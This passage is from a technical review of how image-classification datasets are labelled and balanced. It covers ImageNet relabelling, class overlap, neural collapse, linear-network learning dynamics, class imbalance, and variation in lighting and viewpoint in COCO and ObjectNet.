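| One valid class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
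| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for about 12% of the images, including those with no valid class. Only 57.4% contain a single class and have the correct label, as image classification usually assumes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, relabelled 625 classes and found no valid class for about 5% of images.

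A third of the images have several valid classes, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier efforts. This share depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but stopped because they were labelling specks that they could identify only from context. Most of the 16,666 images with several valid classes contain several objects, but in about 900 of them all the labels belong to a single object, such as a wall clock that is also an analogue clock.

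Volkov and colleagues then rescored ten models on the 48,114 images with a valid class, accepting any valid label or its synonym. The table gives percentages for five of them.

| | Original labels | New labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 80.92 | 46.11 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.82 | 88.43 | 93.55 | 42.96 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 | 94.08 | 35.87 |
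| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 93.79 | 36.74 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.91 | 35.58 |

EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels, while SigLIP 2 learned from captioned pictures and GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model. Scores should rise when more answers count as correct, but EVA-02's barely did. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points on pictures whose original label was right, but trails it by more than 10 on those whose label was wrong. Difficult pictures alone would not reverse the two models' order. A likelier explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet have learned its labelling habits along with its objects. The annotators also used model suggestions, which may have tilted the new labels somewhat towards language models.

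DINOv3 was trained without class labels, but its score comes from a $k$-NN vote among the 11 nearest labelled images. It does about as badly as EVA-02 on images whose original label was wrong. Faulty labels can therefore affect the answers even when they were not used to train the encoder.

The recount covers only the validation set, but an encoder learns from the training set. OpenCLIP's results for laptops and tiger cats suggest that the training set has similar problems, though no one has checked its 1.28 million images by hand as carefully.

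### Measuring overlap and variety

Relabelling finds overlap in meaning and content. To measure how much classes look alike, researchers compare embeddings or other image features. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Bias in Few-shot Image Recognition*, use two averages. They first rescale every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. The similarity of two images with features $x$ and $x'$ is then

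$$k(x,x')=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+1}},$$

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Intra-concept visual consistency is the average similarity of two different images from the same class $C$, and inter-concept visual similarity is the average for one image from class $C$ and one from class $C'$. If the classes have $n$ and $n'$ images, these are

$$c(C)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(x_i,x_j),\qquad s(C,C')=\frac{1}{n\,n'}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}k(x_i,x'_j).$$

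Averaging $c$ over all classes and $s$ over all pairs of classes gives two numbers for a whole dataset. Classes are easier to separate when the average $c$ is well above the average $s$.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the consistency within classes and the similarity between them for four datasets, each with 84 classes of 600 images. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet, they found that consistency exceeded similarity by 0.23 percentage points for places, 0.21 for ImageNet objects, 0.19 for food and 0.18 for flowers. The classes overlap to different degrees even though the four datasets are the same size and equally balanced.

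The gaps are small because the features have so many dimensions that all images are far apart. For the ImageNet objects, the two averages are 5.11% and 4.90%, which correspond to distances of roughly 19.5 and 20.4. The order of the gaps also depends on the features. With a simple texture descriptor, food had the smallest gap of the four and flowers had the second smallest. Overlap measured this way depends on both the dataset and the encoder, and an encoder trained on ImageNet may measure similarity between food images poorly.

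Classes can also differ in how much variety they cover. "Bird" includes swans, sparrows and penguins, while "swan" covers only part of that range, so 100 images of each don't teach a network equally much about the class. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance*, call this variety the semantic scale of a class, and measure it by the volume that the class's embeddings fill. For $m$ images with embeddings of $d$ numbers each, placed in the columns of a matrix $Z$ after subtracting their mean,

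$$S'=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\left(I+\tfrac{d}{m}ZZ^{\top}\right)=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log_2(1+d\lambda_j),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the embeddings along the $j$-th of their main directions. Because of the logarithm, spreading over many directions counts for more than spreading far along one. In two dimensions, a class with variance 1 in both directions has a scale of 1.58, and a class with variance 2 in one direction and none in the other has 1.16.

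Ma and colleagues also multiply each class's scale, which measures its variety, by a weight that accounts for overlap by falling when the class's centre lies close to the centres of other classes. They tested this product on the ten equal-sized classes of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. The correlation with the network's accuracy on each class was 0.54 for variety alone, 0.17 for the distance weight alone and 0.79 for the product.

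With only ten classes, a correlation of 0.54 could easily arise by chance. The 0.79 is stronger evidence, but Ma and colleagues picked the best of five versions of the weight using these same classes. They also trained networks with a larger penalty for errors on classes of small scale. This raised the accuracy of eight networks by 0.7 to 1.5 points on ImageNet and the balanced collection CIFAR-100. The gains are modest, but they show there was still something to correct when class sizes were equal.

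### Ten classes, six of them dogs

A hypothetical dataset has ten classes of 100 images each. Six of the classes are dog breeds, and the other four are trucks, teapots, guitars and oak trees. The dataset is balanced by the usual definition because its classes are the same size, but 600 of its images show dogs and 400 do not.

The dataset's ten classes form 45 pairs. Six of the classes are dog breeds, so a third of the pairs (15) are between two breeds. Another 24 are between a breed and something else, and the remaining 6 have no dog. If the dataset had two breeds and eight unrelated classes, only one pair would be between breeds and 28 would have no dog, although there would still be 1,000 images in ten equal classes.

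Counting pairs of classes understates how much training goes into telling breeds apart, because some pairs are harder than others. In ordinary training with class labels, the network gives each class a probability, and each step lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose after some training, a picture of a dog gets 0.50 for its own breed, 0.09 for each of the other five breeds and 0.0125 for each of the other four classes. A picture of anything else gets 0.91 for its own class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Adding up the probabilities given to wrong classes over all 1,000 images shows how much training goes into each kind of distinction.

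| Distinction | Class pairs | Share of pairs | Wrong probability | Share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two breeds | 15 | 33% | 600 × 0.45 = 270 | 80% |
| Between a breed and something else | 24 | 53% | 600 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.06 = 54 | 16% |
| Between two classes without dogs | 6 | 13% | 400 × 0.03 = 12 | 4% |

At this stage, four fifths of the push goes into features that separate breeds, such as the shape of the ears. Only 4% goes into telling guitars from teapots, which the network already does well enough for these ten classes. The exact shares depend on the invented probabilities, but the direction doesn't, as long as breeds are harder to tell apart than the rest. (How this changes the embeddings is the subject of the next section.)

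CIFAR-10 has the same proportions, with six animal classes and four vehicle classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives an ordinary network's accuracy on each class after balanced training. Accuracy ranges from 91.4% for automobiles to 62.5% for cats, and averages 85% for the vehicles and 73% for the animals. Crowding may be one reason for the gap, but it can't be the only one, because automobiles and trucks look fairly similar and still have the two highest scores. Animals also change shape as they move, which may make them harder to recognize.

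### Balancing men and women within each label

Besides making class sizes equal, dataset makers can balance an attribute within every class. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this with gender in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using captions and annotations that distinguish only men and women. They took pictures of people from COCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for actions such as cooking. They discarded pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each label, then trained networks to predict only the objects or actions.

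To test for traces of gender, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the "attacker", to predict the person's gender from the labels alone. They call its accuracy dataset leakage. Model leakage is the accuracy of an attacker given the first network's output scores instead. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Because the first network makes mistakes, they also measured dataset leakage after adding random errors to the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. They define bias amplification as model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage.

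| | Men / women in training | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

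After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the networks' outputs still revealed a good deal, and amplification didn't fall at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. Men and women may appear equally often in pictures of cooking, but if children are often present too, a network can learn to associate children with cooking. Because children appear more often with women, the score for "cooking" then carries information about gender. Balancing a feature requires labels for it, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

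The amplification figures probably overstate the problem. The attacker on the model received graded scores for every label, while the attacker on the dataset received only yes or no, and graded scores can carry more information even when the network is unbiased. The balanced sets were also smaller, which made the networks less accurate. But gender remained recoverable after careful balancing, and that narrower result doesn't depend on comparing the two attackers.

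*What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) examined face datasets with equal numbers of people and images in each demographic group. The groups still differed in head pose, brightness and image quality, all of which affect recognition. Correcting one attribute at a time may not help much. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) report in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* that reducing one bias often leaves others in place or strengthens them.

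In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such attributes in the frozen embeddings of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, none of which was trained on a balanced version of the test data. They used 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities, and treated one attribute in each pair as the label and the other as unwanted. They first altered the embeddings so that images with and without the unwanted attribute had the same mean embedding. Then they tried to recover the unwanted attribute among images with the same label, so that the label couldn't reveal it.

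They measured success by the chance that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The averages for the four encoders were between 0.86 and 0.90, so equalising the means had removed less than a tenth of the advantage over guessing. This is not very surprising, because the attributes are plainly visible and a general-purpose encoder should retain them. The result shows that information about the attributes remains after the means are equalised, but not that a classifier for the label relies on it.

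Their medical example comes closer to showing that. In a collection of chest X-rays, about 39% of images with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, compared with 1% of the other images. He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on unaltered embeddings to detect only the collapsed lung. Its scores also predicted whether an image showed a tube, with a ranking accuracy of 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis alone. The classifier had picked up something about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, as one would expect if it used the tube as a shortcut.

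## How does training turn overlapping classes into neighbourhoods?

Trained encoders usually place beagles closer to huskies than to trucks, even though class labels contain no information about which classes are alike. In ordinary training, calling a beagle a husky is as much of an error as calling it a truck, so labels alone would place beagles equally far from both. Beagles end up closer to huskies because the similarity of the images affects what a network learns and in what order.

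### Neural collapse

Labels can override much of this similarity if training goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on balanced versions of seven image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They continued training after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. The embeddings of the training images gradually approached a symmetric arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

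1. All images of a class have the same embedding, which is the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all images, have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

The size of the angle follows from the symmetry. With equal class sizes, the class means sum to zero when measured from the overall mean. If $K$ vectors $u_i$ of length 1 sum to zero and every pair has cosine $c$, then

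$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{K}u_i\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

In a fully collapsed network, the cosine between any two centred class means is −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000, so the beagle mean is exactly as far from the husky mean as from the truck mean.

Most theories of neural collapse leave out the images and assume training can set each embedding freely, subject only to the labels and a penalty on large values. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imbalance Trouble* that this is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are at right angles to one another. In such a model no two images have anything in common, so it can't explain why huskies would be closer than trucks.

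Collapse is also a limit that training may not reach. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it in practice. According to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), it depends on the optimizer, the rule that converts errors into weight changes. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) does include input data, but proves a weaker kind of collapse, in which the embeddings of a class share a direction but may differ in length.

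### A small network with overlapping classes

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. They trained it to predict properties of living things, such as "can move" or "has petals". It learned to separate animals from plants before it separated birds from fish. A variant of their example shows the effect of similarity in the inputs when the labels treat all classes alike.

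Suppose there are eight classes, four dog breeds and four vehicles, and each class has a single input vector

$$x_i=a\,g+b\,e_i.$$

All classes in a group share the direction $g$ (dogs have one, vehicles another), and each class has its own direction $e_i$. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The larger $a$ is relative to $b$, the more the classes in a group overlap. The network computes an embedding $h=W_1x$ and then a score for each class, $W_2h$. Training reduces the squared difference between these scores and a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

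How fast the network learns a distinction depends on how strongly it appears in the inputs. A pattern over the $n$ classes of a group is a set of weights $p_i$ whose squares sum to 1, and its squared strength is

$$s^2=\Big\lVert\sum_i p_i x_i\Big\rVert^2=a^2\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)^2+b^2.$$

Every class has the same weight, $1/\sqrt n$, in the group pattern, so the pattern's squared strength is $b^2+na^2$. For a difference within the group, such as beagle minus husky, the weights sum to zero, so the squared strength is just $b^2$. With $a=b=1$ and $n=4$, the squared strengths are 5 and 1, and the strengths are about 2.24 and 1.

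In the solution by Saxe and colleagues, each pattern grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, in a time roughly proportional to $1/s$. Let $A$ be the weight that the two layers together give to a pattern, and $A_0$ its small starting value. In suitable units of time,

$$A(t)=\frac{1/s}{1+\left(\frac{1}{sA_0}-1\right)e^{-st}}.$$

This assumes small random starting weights, small training steps and at least eight numbers in the embedding. Saxe and colleagues also assumed uncorrelated inputs, as did the earlier *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), but here the inputs within a group are correlated. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), the solution still holds if the patterns linking inputs to outputs are also uncorrelated patterns in the inputs themselves. Eight equally common classes with one input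 each meet this condition.

If $A_g$ is the weight of the group pattern and $A_d$ the weight of the differences, the cosine between the embeddings of two breeds is $(5A_g-A_d)/(5A_g+3A_d)$. Both weights start at 0.001 in the table.

| Time | Group pattern learned | Differences learned | Cosine between two breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 65% | 2% | 0.95 |
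| 5 | 99% | 13% | 0.80 |
| 7 | 100% | 52% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 0.25 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0.24 |

The cosine between a breed and a vehicle is 0 throughout. The cosine between breeds starts at 0.50, the same as between their inputs, because a wide layer of random weights roughly preserves angles. Real networks also start with some useful similarity. Kim, Parviainen and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models*, found that convolutional networks with random weights matched predefined class hierarchies better than chance.

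The network then learns "dog" before it learns any breed. At time 4 it gives a beagle a score of about a quarter for each of the four breeds, and the breeds' embeddings are close together. The differences between breeds grow later and move their embeddings apart.

Some of the original similarity remains at the end of training. After subtracting the overall mean, the cosine is 0.03 between two breeds and −0.27 between a breed and a vehicle. Under neural collapse, which is also defined after subtracting the mean, both would be −0.14. A breed's average cosine with the seven other classes is −0.14 with or without collapse, because the centred embeddings have equal lengths and must sum to zero. Setting $a=0$, so that the inputs have nothing in common, produces the collapsed arrangement exactly.

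With greater overlap, the classes separate later and less completely. If $b$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the group pattern is 20 times as strong as the differences, so the differences take roughly 20 times as long to learn. The final cosine between breeds is 0.83. If $b$ is 0, the classes have identical inputs, like ImageNet's duplicate pictures, and never separate.

The same calculation applies to the hypothetical balanced dataset with six dog breeds and four unrelated classes. With $a=b=1$, the pattern common to all dogs has strength $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6, each unrelated class has strength $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, and the differences between breeds have strength 1. The network therefore learns to recognise guitars and teapots before it can separate the breeds. Separating ten class means takes nine directions in the embedding space. Five of these only distinguish between breeds, compared with one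 if the dataset had two breeds and eight unrelated classes.

### Merging labels

Real networks are nonlinear, and each class has many different images. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested the competing effects of images and labels in such networks. The study merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs without regard to what they showed, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it had collapsed by the usual measures.

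Early in training, the embeddings formed groups corresponding to the ten original classes. The merged pairs moved together later. At the end, two airplanes were still closer on average than an airplane and a dog, although training never required the network to distinguish airplanes from dogs.

To measure how well the embeddings still separated the original classes, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu reduced them to two dimensions and split each of the five groups into two clusters, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten clusters. With the most favourable matching of clusters to classes, the classifier was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The separation between the original classes was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training set.

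A nearest-neighbour search compares distances and ignores their absolute size. Even when a class has shrunk almost to a point, the small remaining differences determine which of its images are closest to one another. An airplane's nearest neighbours would therefore mostly be other airplanes. Dogs were the next closest kind of image because of the labels.

Airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart, so the experiment is weaker evidence about classes that overlap. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also trained a network on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each made of five related classes. Bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together, but were separate from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same superclass. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the researchers merged classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. An encoder trained with broad labels may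 therefore keep some distinctions that its labels don't require, but it is likely to lose those between classes that look alike.

They also tried the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The embeddings first moved towards ten groups. Their final arrangement reflected the twenty labels, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the other classes. Since the halves differed only in their labels, separating them must have required some memorisation.

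These results may not hold for every encoder. The structure within merged classes appeared in the ResNet and DenseNet architectures but not in VGG, an older design. Its strength also depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### How similarity changes during training

In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) tracked the similarity between differently labelled classes, whereas the merged-label experiment examined images with the same label. They trained six networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, for 400 passes through Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. After each pass, they calculated the cosine between the final layer's weight vectors for every pair of classes and compared the results with how close the class names are in WordNet.

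They found three phases. In the first, similar classes moved together and dissimilar ones moved apart. The average cosine between each class and its most similar 5% of classes peaked after about 15 passes in the convolutional networks and about 40 in the transformers. In the second phase, the closest classes moved apart again, and in the third the pattern was fairly stable. The similarity rose and fell as in the linear example, but it didn't disappear. The match with WordNet declined only slightly after its peak.

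The order in which the networks learned also fits the example. Their match with WordNet improved mostly in the first 25 passes, while accuracy kept improving substantially for 50 to 100. After five passes, ResNet-18's weight vectors already formed two large blocks, one for animals and one for artefacts, but it still often confused unrelated classes. Over the following passes, more of the networks' errors were between related classes, and the errors that remained late in training often involved unusual images.

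Weight vectors are only a substitute for embeddings. Under the third property of neural collapse, they point in the same directions as the embeddings, but these networks may not have collapsed. Filus and Żarski altered the training images with random crops, blur and colour changes, whereas Papyan and colleagues did not. Changing the images on every pass makes them harder to memorise, which may have kept the networks further from equal angles.

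Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, saw similarity disappear more completely, but their experiments used next-token prediction in artificial languages, not images. In the simplest language, each input consists of an ID number, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The network predicts one of eight answers, such as "red circle". The answers "red circle" and "red square" are separate labels, just as "beagle" and "husky" are, and nothing in the labels indicates that they share a colour.

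The networks nevertheless arranged their embeddings by shared colour and shape early in training. In some networks, the correlation between the similarity of two embeddings and the number of attributes they shared was close to 1. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the embeddings were approaching the equal angles of neural collapse. Larger networks had the clearest structure early on and lost the most of it later. In a third, more complicated language, the networks with the smallest embeddings kept more of this structure.

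Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model much like the linear network above, but with the embeddings rescaled to length 1. In this model, the similarity fades until all angles are equal. Without the rescaling, some similarity remains permanently, as it does between the dog breeds in the example. The similarity's eventual disappearance may therefore depend on details of the network's design.

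They suggest that the results also help explain image classifiers. That is plausible for the early phase, which Filus and Żarski observed in all six of their networks. It is less certain that similarity between image classes would vanish with enough training. The toy language has only 800 examples, so training for 10,000 passes is practical, and its categories are much tidier than those in photographs. For image encoders trained for a few hundred passes, the evidence suggests that the similarity partially fades.

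### Unequal class sizes

The symmetric arrangement also requires classes of equal size. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out the arrangement for $k$ classes of unequal size, again using a model with free embeddings and no images. As the penalty on large values approaches zero, the best solution gives scores proportional to $1-1/k$ for the right class and $-1/k$ for each wrong one, whatever the class sizes. Images in the same class still share one embedding, but the angles between classes change and the weight vectors no longer line up with the class means.

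Their main example has four classes, two with 50 images each and two with 5. Their theorem implies the following cosines.

| Pair of classes | Equal sizes | 10 to 1, weight vectors | 10 to 1, class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two common classes | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.19 |
| A common and a rare class | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| Two rare classes | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.65 |

The weight vectors of the two rare classes move closer together, while their embeddings move further apart. The embeddings of the rare classes are also about 1.5 times as long as those of the common ones, because the penalty on embeddings is summed over all images. Long embeddings for 5 images add less to the penalty than long embeddings for 50, so in the solution the rare classes have longer embeddings and shorter weight vectors.

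As the imbalance between common and rare classes grows without limit, the weight vectors of all the rare classes converge to a single direction, an effect known as minority collapse. Someone who judges similarity only by these vectors could conclude that the encoder confuses the rare classes, even though their embeddings are far apart.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the theory with two kinds of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with class imbalances of up to 100 to 1. The trained networks came closer to the predicted arrangement than to equal angles. However, embeddings matched the prediction less well than weight vectors did, and networks approached it more slowly when the imbalance was larger. The last column of the table is therefore a less reliable guide to real encoders than the column before it.

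With only two classes, the theory predicts that the class means point in opposite directions, however unequal the classes are. *A Tale of Two Classes* (Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for supervised contrastive learning. During the main training, this method compares the embeddings of images in a batch directly, without a final layer. It raises the cosine between images with the same label and lowers it between images with different labels.

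The researchers made three two-class datasets from photographs of plants, insects and mammals, and varied the share of the rarer class while keeping the total number of images constant. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a small balanced set and tested it on balanced data, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| | Equal classes | 5% rare | 1% rare | 1% rare, labels used only for the rare class |
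|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oaks and flowering plants | 93.7% | 56.2% | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| Bees and wasps | 93.3% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Hoofed mammals and carnivores | 80.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% | 75.3% |

When the rare class made up 5% or 1% of the images, the embeddings of both classes gathered in one small region. The usual measure of quality, the average distance between images of the same class, looked excellent because all distances were small. Mildenberger and colleagues therefore measured the share of images in each neighbourhood that had the same class as the image at its centre. It was close to 50%, so the classes were almost evenly mixed.

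They argue that this happens because nearly every image in a batch belongs to the common class and is pulled towards all the others in that class. They proved that the training signal in the last layer shrinks as the number of images with the same label grows. Once the common class has gathered at one point, little training signal remains to move it. In the last column, the method used labels only for the rare class and matched each common-class image only with altered copies of itself. Accuracy recovered by 18 to 31 points with the same images, so a shortage of rare examples can't be the main cause of the failure.

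This shows that a theoretically optimal arrangement may be a poor guide to what training produces. It doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the training objective is different. Ordinary training with extra weight on the rare class also did badly here, with accuracies between 57% and 63% when the rare class made up 1% of the images.

### Labels, images and length of training

The linear network also shows where an unfamiliar class would go. Suppose the network receives a fox after training on the four breeds and four vehicles. The fox's input contains the dogs' shared direction $g$ and a direction of its own that was absent from training. The first layer still has only its small starting weights for the fox's own direction, so the fox's embedding depends almost entirely on $g$. This embedding has a cosine of 0.65 with every breed and 0 with every vehicle. Two breeds have a cosine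 of only 0.24 with each other, so the fox is closer to each breed than the breeds are to one another. A wolf, whose input combines $g$ with another unfamiliar direction, would get almost the same embedding.

The fox is near the dogs because their images share features that the vehicle images lack. The network can separate the breeds, but not the fox from the wolf, because only the breeds had labels that required it to. The exact distances depend on how long the network trains. At time 3, when the network has learned most of "dog" and little about the breeds, the fox's cosine to each breed is 0.98. By the end of training it has fallen to 0.65, although the network has never seen a fox.

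## How uneven are lighting, viewpoint and sensor settings across training images?

Two photographs of the same fox can differ in lighting, viewpoint and camera settings, which the linear network example left out. Few training sets cover these conditions evenly. To find out how much this matters, researchers count how often each condition appears in existing datasets, or photograph objects under chosen conditions and test where trained networks fail.

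### Overall and class-linked imbalance

An overall imbalance leaves some conditions with few examples, while a class-linked imbalance gives the encoder a shortcut. Cramér's $V$, a standard statistic for tables of counts, measures how strongly classes and conditions go together. The table has a row for each of $r$ classes and a column for each of $c$ conditions. $O_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ in condition $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number one would expect if class and condition were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total divided by the number of images $n$. Then

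$$\chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}.$$

$V$ is 0 when every class has the same mix of conditions. If there are at least as many classes as conditions, $V$ is 1 when each class occurs in only one condition.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of dogs, 80 of them bright and 20 dark, and 100 pictures of trucks, 20 of them bright and 80 dark. Each expected count is 50, and each actual count differs from it by 30, so $\chi^2=4\times 900/50=72$ and $V=\sqrt{72/200}=0.6$. A rule that ignores the objects and calls every bright picture a dog and every dark one a truck is right 80% of the time, even though the classes are the same size and half the pictures are bright. The table compares this dataset with three others of the same size.

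| Dogs, bright / dark | Trucks, bright / dark | Dark pictures overall | $V$ | Best accuracy from light alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 50% | 0.6 | 80% |
| 95 / 5 | 65 / 35 | 20% | 0.38 | 65% |

If each class has 90 bright pictures and 10 dark ones, the encoder sees few dark pictures, but it can't use brightness as a shortcut for telling the classes apart. If 95 of 100 dog pictures and 65 of 100 truck pictures are bright, the encoder still sees relatively few dark pictures, and it can also use brightness to help tell dogs from trucks.

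$V$ is rarely exactly 0, even when class and condition are unrelated, because $\chi^2$ then averages about $(r-1)(c-1)$ by chance. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each and two lighting conditions, this gives a $V$ of about 0.14, so a value that small would not be evidence of a shortcut.

### Exposure in COCO and PASCAL VOC

Cameras usually save their settings in the image file, which makes some recording conditions easy to count. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) counted them for COCO and PASCAL VOC 2007 in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*. Both datasets consist of Flickr photographs, and Flickr still had the settings for 59% of COCO's training images and 31% of VOC's images.

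The two collections had similar distributions of exposure time (how long the sensor collects light) and ISO (how sensitive the sensor is to light). Most exposures were shorter than a tenth of a second, with a peak around 1/60, and most ISO settings were between 100 and 800. Nearly 90% of the COCO images combined a very short exposure with an ISO of 800 or less.

Tsotsos and colleagues also used the settings to estimate how bright each scene was, assuming the photographer had exposed it properly. By their estimate, 61% of COCO's training images came from bright scenes (above 5,120 lux), 27% from medium light and 12% from low light (up to 320 lux, which includes many rooms lit by lamps).

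The 12% may be too low. For an f-number $N$ (which is higher for a narrower lens opening), an exposure time of $t$ seconds and an ISO of $S$, the standard exposure value is

$$EV=\log_2\frac{100\,N^2}{t\,S}.$$

The formula printed in the paper adds an ISO term to $N^2/t$ instead of dividing $N^2/t$ by it, so ISO hardly affects the result. A photograph at f/4, 1/60 of a second and ISO 1600 has a standard exposure value of 5.9, which counts as low light, but the printed formula gives 9.9, which counts as medium light. This may be only a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, they counted many dim rooms as medium light.

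Tsotsos and colleagues then tested four detectors trained on COCO, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, on images grouped by exposure time and ISO. The detectors were about as accurate as usual on images with common settings, but their accuracy varied widely on images with rare ones. All four showed much the same pattern. They caution that the groups with rare settings had few images and may have contained different objects.

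An earlier experiment by two of the researchers avoided that problem. They photographed each of five objects once at every combination of seven light levels and 64 pairings of shutter speed and sensor gain. The accuracy of four older detectors depended strongly on both the light level and the camera settings.

These counts are history, and they describe photographs from one website. They also cover each collection as a whole, so they establish an overall imbalance but not a class-linked one. (The next section reports class-linked measurements in ImageNet and LAION.)

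### Viewpoint and background in ObjectNet

Image files don't record which side of a chair faces the camera, so for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to take new photographs of household objects at home. For each picture, a computer randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. An outline on the worker's phone showed how to position the object. The workers saw no example pictures, because these might have led them to choose typical-looking objects.

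Barbu and colleagues discarded about half of the photographs, leaving 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The random choices were meant to remove both kinds of imbalance, although some objects are harder to turn upside down than others. The dataset's rules allow it to be used only for testing, not for training.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet in 2012 to PNASNet-5L in 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time.

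Barbu and colleagues don't normally allow training on ObjectNet, but they made an exception and retrained the final layer of one network, ResNet-152, on ObjectNet pictures. They kept the rest of the network, and so its embeddings, unchanged after ImageNet training. Accuracy on the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, but reached only 50% with 64. This suggests that the embeddings separated the objects poorly.

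How much each condition contributed is less clear. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes, which produces a gap even if the settings make no difference. In a class with 160 pictures, about the average, and an expected accuracy of 30% in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst.

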